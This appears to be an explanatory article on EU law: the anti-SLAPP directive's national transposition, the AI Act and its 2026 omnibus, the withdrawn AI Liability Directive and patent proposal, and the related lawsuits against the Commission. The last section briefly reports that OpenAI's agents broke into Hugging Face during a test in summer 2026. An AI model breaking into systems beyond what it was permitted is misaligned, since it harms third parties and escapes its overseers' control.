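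There is a reasonable case for that caution. If every defamation claimant had to sue in the defendant's country, a private citizen falsely accused of a crime by a foreign tabloid would have to pay for a case abroad, which is the burden Wölken wanted to remove from journalists. The same difficulty arose with the 2021 report, when Metsola said that "the key issue is balance".

### Access to justice and the domestic gap

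Lawyers and judges who object to the directive have mostly worried about its effect on people with genuine claims. Sabine Fuhrmann, who gave evidence to the Bundestag for Germany's federal bar, welcomed the directive's aim but warned against making legitimate rights harder to enforce. Fuhrmann (2026) also considered some of its compulsory rules alien to German law and difficult to apply. The clearest example of the risk to genuine claimants is security, which someone with a good case but little money might be unable to provide.

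The directive also protects people with legitimate claims. Judges may refuse to require security from a claimant and can take both parties' finances into account. A well-founded claim cannot count as abusive, and a claimant can appeal against early dismissal. Judges should also withhold the directive's safeguards from a defendant who spread fabricated allegations to damage someone's reputation. It is not known whether courts will use these powers sensibly. Governments have until May 2030 to send the Commission the data they have, and the Commission's first report is due a year later.

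Press-freedom groups make the opposite complaint, that the directive protects too few people. A newspaper sued by a local developer in a local court usually falls outside it, however abusive the case. Wölken could not have fixed this in the trilogue because the treaty limits the directive to cross-border cases, though the broad definition of "cross-border" reduces the problem. National governments can apply the same rules to domestic cases, since the directive sets only minimum standards.

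In autumn 2026, the legal scholar Justin Borg-Barthet told two parliamentary committees at a hearing that separating domestic from cross-border cases risks legal uncertainty and weaker remedies, according to Scottish Legal News' *Aberdeen academic addresses European Parliament on anti-SLAPP protections*. A defendant may first have to pay lawyers to argue about whether the case is domestic or cross-border.

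### National laws after the deadline

Member states had until 7 May 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only a handful fully implemented it on time, according to monitoring cited in a July 2026 statement by the International Press Institute, a press-freedom group.

France adopted the rules just in time, in a decree dated 30 April and published on 5 May. Granchet (2026) reports in *Transposition de la directive anti-SLAPP en droit français* that free-speech campaigners had hoped for more. Malta, where Caruana Galizia worked, also adopted the rules but limited them to cross-border cases, so the law named after her does not protect a Maltese journalist facing a Maltese claimant in a purely local dispute.

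On 15 July the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 14 states for failing to report national laws that fully implement the directive: Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Spain. They had two months to reply, according to the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*. If the Commission finds a reply unsatisfactory, it can issue a reasoned opinion, a formal demand to comply, and later take the state to the EU's Court of Justice. Among the 14, Greece and Spain had bills close to completion, while the International Press Institute saw little or no progress in Italy and Hungary.

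In June 2026, a month after the deadline, Poland's president approved a law that goes further than the directive requires by covering domestic as well as cross-border cases. The institute recommends it as a model.

Austria is taking a similar approach. Its parliament's justice committee approved a bill on 2 December 2026 with the votes of the governing parties, according to APA-OTS's *Paket gegen SLAPP-Klagen* (2026). The full chamber has yet to vote. The Social Democrats' justice spokeswoman, Selma Yildirim, said in APA-OTS's *SPÖ-Yildirim* (2026) that including domestic cases had been important to her party. In APA-OTS's *Anti-SLAPP-Gesetz ist ein guter Anfang, aber Einschüchterung bleibt möglich* (2026), Amnesty International and Reporters Without Borders also welcomed the inclusion of domestic cases, but they criticised the lack of protection in criminal and administrative cases and wanted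 changes to the penalties for abusive claims.

Germany, Wölken's country, chose the narrower scope. The Bundesregierung (federal government) sent its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/1069* (2026), to the Bundestag in February 2026. The justice ministry, which the SPD runs, was responsible for it. The Bundestag was still debating the bill on 5 May, two days before the deadline, when the SPD-Fraktion, the party's parliamentary group, used the Day of Local Journalism to call for better protection of local reporters in *Tag des Lokaljournalismus* (2026).

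Under the bill, courts would consider all the circumstances when deciding whether a claimant is abusing the proceedings, an approach borrowed from German competition law. The German judges' association welcomed the decision not to extend the rules beyond what the directive requires (Deutscher Richterbund, 2026). But the Greens (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen) called in a motion for the law to cover domestic cases and the abusive warning letters that German lawyers send before suing, the stage at which the Maltese outlets gave in.

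According to the environmental group Umweltinstitut München, the ministry's first draft had gone further than the government's bill. In a lobby-register entry, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/1069* (2026), the group objected that most of those affected face domestic proceedings and that only 7 of 30 enquiries had a foreign link. The sample is small and comes from an organisation campaigning for a wider law, but if it is roughly representative, the German bill would leave out about three-quarters of the people who ask for help.

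## AI rules, AI liability and the court case against the Commission

Wölken followed a 2020 report on AI for his group and tabled amendments to the AI Act, but he has not been the rapporteur on any of the EU's main AI laws. In July 2025, he took the Commission to court to obtain documents about two proposals it had dropped. One would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI, and the other dealt with patents on technologies such as 5G.

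### The 2020 report and the AI Act

On 20 October 2020, the Parliament adopted a non-binding report on intellectual property and AI by 612 votes to 66, with 54 abstentions, on the same day as Wölken's report on online platforms. The French liberal Stéphane Séjourné was the rapporteur and Wölken was the S&D's shadow rapporteur. MEPs opposed giving AI systems legal personality. They wanted ordinary copyright rules to apply when a person uses AI as a tool, but thought that a work a machine produces on its own might get no copyright, because the law links originality to a human author. Much of what people now make with image and text generators falls between these two cases, and the MEPs did not settle how much human input copyright requires.

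The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Parltrack lists 165 amendments to it under Wölken's name, but members can co-sign amendments, so the count is a poor guide to what he wrote himself.

MEPs wanted people, such as rejected job applicants, to be able to ask for an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them, and the final Act includes that right. They also wanted almost every organisation to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The final Act requires this mainly of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so an ordinary private employer does not have to do it.

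In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI omnibus, which cut back the rules and delayed a core part of them (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The duties for hiring software, for example, now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026.

Even when those duties apply, victims will not be able to claim damages under the Act. Authorities can fine a company that breaks it, but victims have to sue under other laws.

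### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive (AILD) on 28 September 2022 to make such lawsuits easier. Axel Voss, Wölken's opponent on upload filters, was the Parliament's rapporteur. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Parliament had backed a resolution by Voss in 2020 that called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. The Commission chose a milder approach. Victims would still have had to show that someone was at fault under national law, but would have had help with the evidence.

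Suppose a 54-year-old bookkeeper applies for a job and the employer's screening software ranks her too low for an interview. She suspects that it marks down older people. She cannot see how it works, and the employer, which bought it from another company, may not know either. Under the AILD she could have proceeded as follows:

1. She asks the software company for its records on how it trained and tested the system. It refuses.
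2. She asks a court to order disclosure, which she can do before suing anyone. She has to make her claim plausible, for instance by showing that younger applicants with weaker qualifications got interviews. The order can cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court has to take trade secrets into account, as Verfassungsblog (2025) explains.
3. If the company ignores the order, the court presumes that it breached the duty she wanted to prove. The company can try to rebut this.
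4. Suppose the company complies, and the records show that it trained the system on data with hardly any successful applicants over 50, in breach of the AI Act. If it is reasonably likely that this affected her ranking, the court presumes that it did. The company can rebut that too, perhaps by running her application through a corrected version and getting the same result.

The presumption in the last step covers only the link between the company's fault and the software's output, so the bookkeeper would still have had to prove that the low ranking caused her a loss. That could have been difficult if 200 people had applied for one job. The amount she could claim would have depended on national law.

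EU equality law already gives her some protection. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But the Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer. Equality law is also aimed at the employer, whereas the AILD would have given her a way to get the software company's records and a better chance of holding that company liable.

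### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The Commission proposed a revision of the Product Liability Directive at the same time, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The tech industry argues that this law already deals with AI liability, which is partly true.

| Subject | Revised Product Liability Directive | AILD proposal |
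|---|---|---|
| What the victim must show | A defect caused the harm; fault does not matter | Someone was at fault |
| Main defendants | Manufacturers, including software developers, and importers | Anyone at fault, including a company that uses an AI system |
| Who can claim | Individuals | Individuals and companies |
| Harm covered | Death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, loss of private data | Any harm that national law compensates |
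| Disclosure of evidence | Yes | Yes, but only for high-risk AI |
| Presumptions in the victim's favour | Yes | Yes |

If an AI system in a medical device miscalculated the bookkeeper's insulin dose and injured her, the revised directive would help her more than the AILD, because she would not have to prove that anyone was careless. It does not help her as a rejected applicant, because she cannot claim under it for discrimination or lost earnings alone.

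### The withdrawal of the AILD

On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the AILD because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It left open whether it would make a new proposal or choose another approach, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

This was a forecast, because serious negotiations had not begun. MEPs had suspended work on the file until they finished the AI Act, and the Commission sent an updated text only in July 2024. JURI held a hearing on 30 January 2025, twelve days before the announcement, and Voss planned to publish a draft in June. In the Council, officials had held only preliminary discussions. Poland, which chaired the Council at the time, was interested in continuing.

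The forecast may still have been right. On 20 May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee rejected the proposal by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The committee thought it too early to judge whether the EU needed the directive, since the AI Act and the new product rules had barely started to apply. It advised JURI to propose rejection too.

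The Commission also wanted to simplify EU law. *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, argued that member states would have applied the directive in different ways. But without it, victims and companies face 27 national systems with no common rules on AI. Her objection is a better argument for a directly applicable regulation than for withdrawing the directive. The Parliament's research service had recommended such a regulation in a September 2024 study, which proposed covering all software and an extension to general-purpose AI.

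The AILD had supporters in several political groups. In spring 2025 Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and former rapporteur on the AI Act, asked the Commission to update the proposal and include it in that year's digital simplification package, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, told Euronews (2025) that the proposal was meant to protect small businesses as well as people, and "not to bully companies". A small employer sued over software it had bought could also have used the AILD's disclosure rule to try to recover its losses from the developer.

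### The patent proposal

The other proposal concerned standard-essential patents (SEPs), which a company must use to make products that work with a technical standard such as 5G or Wi-Fi. Their owners must offer licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A small firm that makes connected alarm systems may not know which patents it needs, whether they are really essential or what its competitors pay. Under the Commission's 2023 proposal, patent owners would have had to enter their patents in a register at the EU's intellectual property office, where experts would have checked a sample. Before the two sides could go to court over a licence, a conciliator would normally have had up to nine months to make a non-binding recommendation on a fair price.

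Wölken was the S&D's shadow rapporteur on the proposal, and the German Christian Democrat Marion Walsmann was the rapporteur. Supporters expected it to help smaller companies negotiate with patent owners such as Nokia, Ericsson and Qualcomm (Genovese, 2025, *European Parliament to take Commission to court over technology patents*). Patent owners objected to the delay before they could enforce their rights, and pointed out that the office in charge had experience with trademarks and designs but not patents.

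The SEP proposal had got much further than the AILD. The Parliament had adopted its position in February 2024, while the Council was still divided. The Commission nevertheless justified the withdrawal partly by saying that neither institution had given "a clear signal of support". That claim is hard to accept in the Parliament's case, unless the Commission thought that the 2024 election had cancelled the vote. Séjourné, by then the EU's industry commissioner, told MEPs in April 2025 that he hoped for a broader agreement.

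### Wölken's requests for documents

Wölken asked the Commission for documents on how it had decided to withdraw the two proposals. He suspected American pressure. The Commission announced the withdrawals during the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, where its president, Ursula von der Leyen, met US Vice President JD Vance, a critic of European tech regulation.

The timing proves little, since the Commission prepares its work programme well in advance. Earlier drafts could help settle the question by showing whether the two withdrawals were already in the programme before the meeting. Wölken spoke of "rumours" and said that his requests had given the Commission a chance to clear them up. He said that the Commission delayed its replies, and on 22 July 2025 he announced that he was suing it.

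An individual MEP would have had little chance of getting a court to overturn the withdrawals, but any EU citizen can ask for documents under a 2001 regulation. If the Commission refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider and then go to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. If the Commission doesn't reply by the deadline, that counts as a refusal, so Wölken could sue without waiting for an answer.

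He brought three of the 18 access-to-documents cases filed against the European Commission at the General Court in 2025: T-483/25, T-662/25 and T-784/25. They are listed in the Commission's annual report on access to documents, *application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026), which does not give their subjects. The court numbers cases in the order it receives them, so T-483/25 is probably the action he announced in July.

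Case T-662/25 concerns the SEP documents and dates from 26 September, according to *Lawsuit challenging European Commission's withdrawal of proposal for regulation* by the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. At least one of the other two cases probably covers the AILD documents, though this is unconfirmed. The General Court decided none of the three cases in 2025 and appears to have issued no judgment in them by early December 2026.

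According to Digital Policy Alert, Wölken makes two main complaints in the SEP case. The first is that the Commission refused access by citing an ongoing decision-making process, although it had already withdrawn the proposal. The regulation protects internal documents more strongly before a decision than afterwards. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, took the formal decision on 16 July and published it on 6 October. It could argue that the matter was still open until 16 July. But applicants have a little over two months to sue, so a case filed on 26 September must concern a refusal from mid-July or later, when that argument was weak or no longer available.

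Wölken also complains that the Commission failed to identify and keep all the relevant documents. Courts normally believe an institution that says it does not have a document. In May 2025, however, *The New York Times* won a case over text messages between von der Leyen and the head of the drug company Pfizer. The General Court found that the Commission had not credibly explained why it could not produce them. That judgment helps Wölken, though he would still need evidence that something is missing.

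### The Parliament's own case

The Parliament is also suing the Commission over the SEP proposal, and the tracker appears to mix up the two disputes. It describes Wölken's case as an attempt to annul the withdrawal and includes a Parliament vote of 25 November 2025 in its timeline, but both details fit the Parliament's case.

| Subject | Wölken v Commission | Parliament v Commission |
|---|---|---|
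| Case number | T-483/25, T-662/25 and T-784/25 | C-727/25 |
| Court | General Court | Court of Justice |
| Aim | Access to documents | Annulment of the SEP withdrawal |
| Effect of winning | Commission must reconsider its refusal | Withdrawal is void, but the Council still has to agree |

JURI called for the action in early November, and Walsmann drafted the request. The Parliament filed the action on 14 November, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 14 November 2025* (2026). Eleven days later the plenary backed it by 334 votes to 294, with 11 abstentions. Genovese reports that the votes in favour came mainly from the left, although Walsmann belongs to the centre-right EPP.

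The Parliament argues that the Commission ended the legislative procedure too early and without solid reasons, and so encroached on the powers of the Parliament and the Council. It also accuses the Commission of ignoring its concerns and failing to explain the decision. In a 2015 ruling on a different proposal, the Court of Justice set the standard that the Commission may withdraw a proposal before the Council has acted on it, but must have grounds that it can support with evidence. The Commission won that case because the Parliament and the Council were about to change its proposal fundamentally. That justification does not apply here, but the Court may accept a long deadlock in the Council as a sufficient reason.

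A ruling is unlikely before 2027, according to ip fray's *CJEU publishes European Parliament's suit against European Commission's decision* (2026), a commentary on patent disputes. Even if the Parliament wins, the Council will be no closer to accepting the proposal.

The Parliament did not bring a similar case over the AILD. On 3 December 2025 JURI voted 20 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend against it (European Parliament, *Minutes*, 2025). The centre-right opposed a lawsuit, and progressive MEPs dropped the idea to avoid weakening the SEP case (Bertuzzi, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, 2025). Their choice made legal sense because the Parliament had never adopted a position on the AILD and would have struggled to show that the Commission had overridden one. Wölken attended the meeting as a substitute but probably did not vote, since other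 Social Democrats cast all five of the group's votes in each of that day's roll-call votes.

### The renewed debate on AI liability

Supporters of the AILD therefore need a new proposal from the Commission. They gained an argument in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that by October, Benifei, Voss and van Sparrentak were all pointing to gaps in the law.

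On 22 October the parties that support von der Leyen clashed over the issue in plenary. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of Wölken's group, called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and asked for it to be reinstated. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who had led the Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules, an argument that holds better for preventing harm than for compensating people for it.

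Bringing back the 2022 text would only partly solve the problem. A company in Hugging Face's position cannot use the Product Liability Directive, which compensates only individuals. It could have claimed under the AILD, but courts could have ordered disclosure only for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent does not automatically count as one. Van Sparrentak wants a new law that also covers the testing and development of AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.
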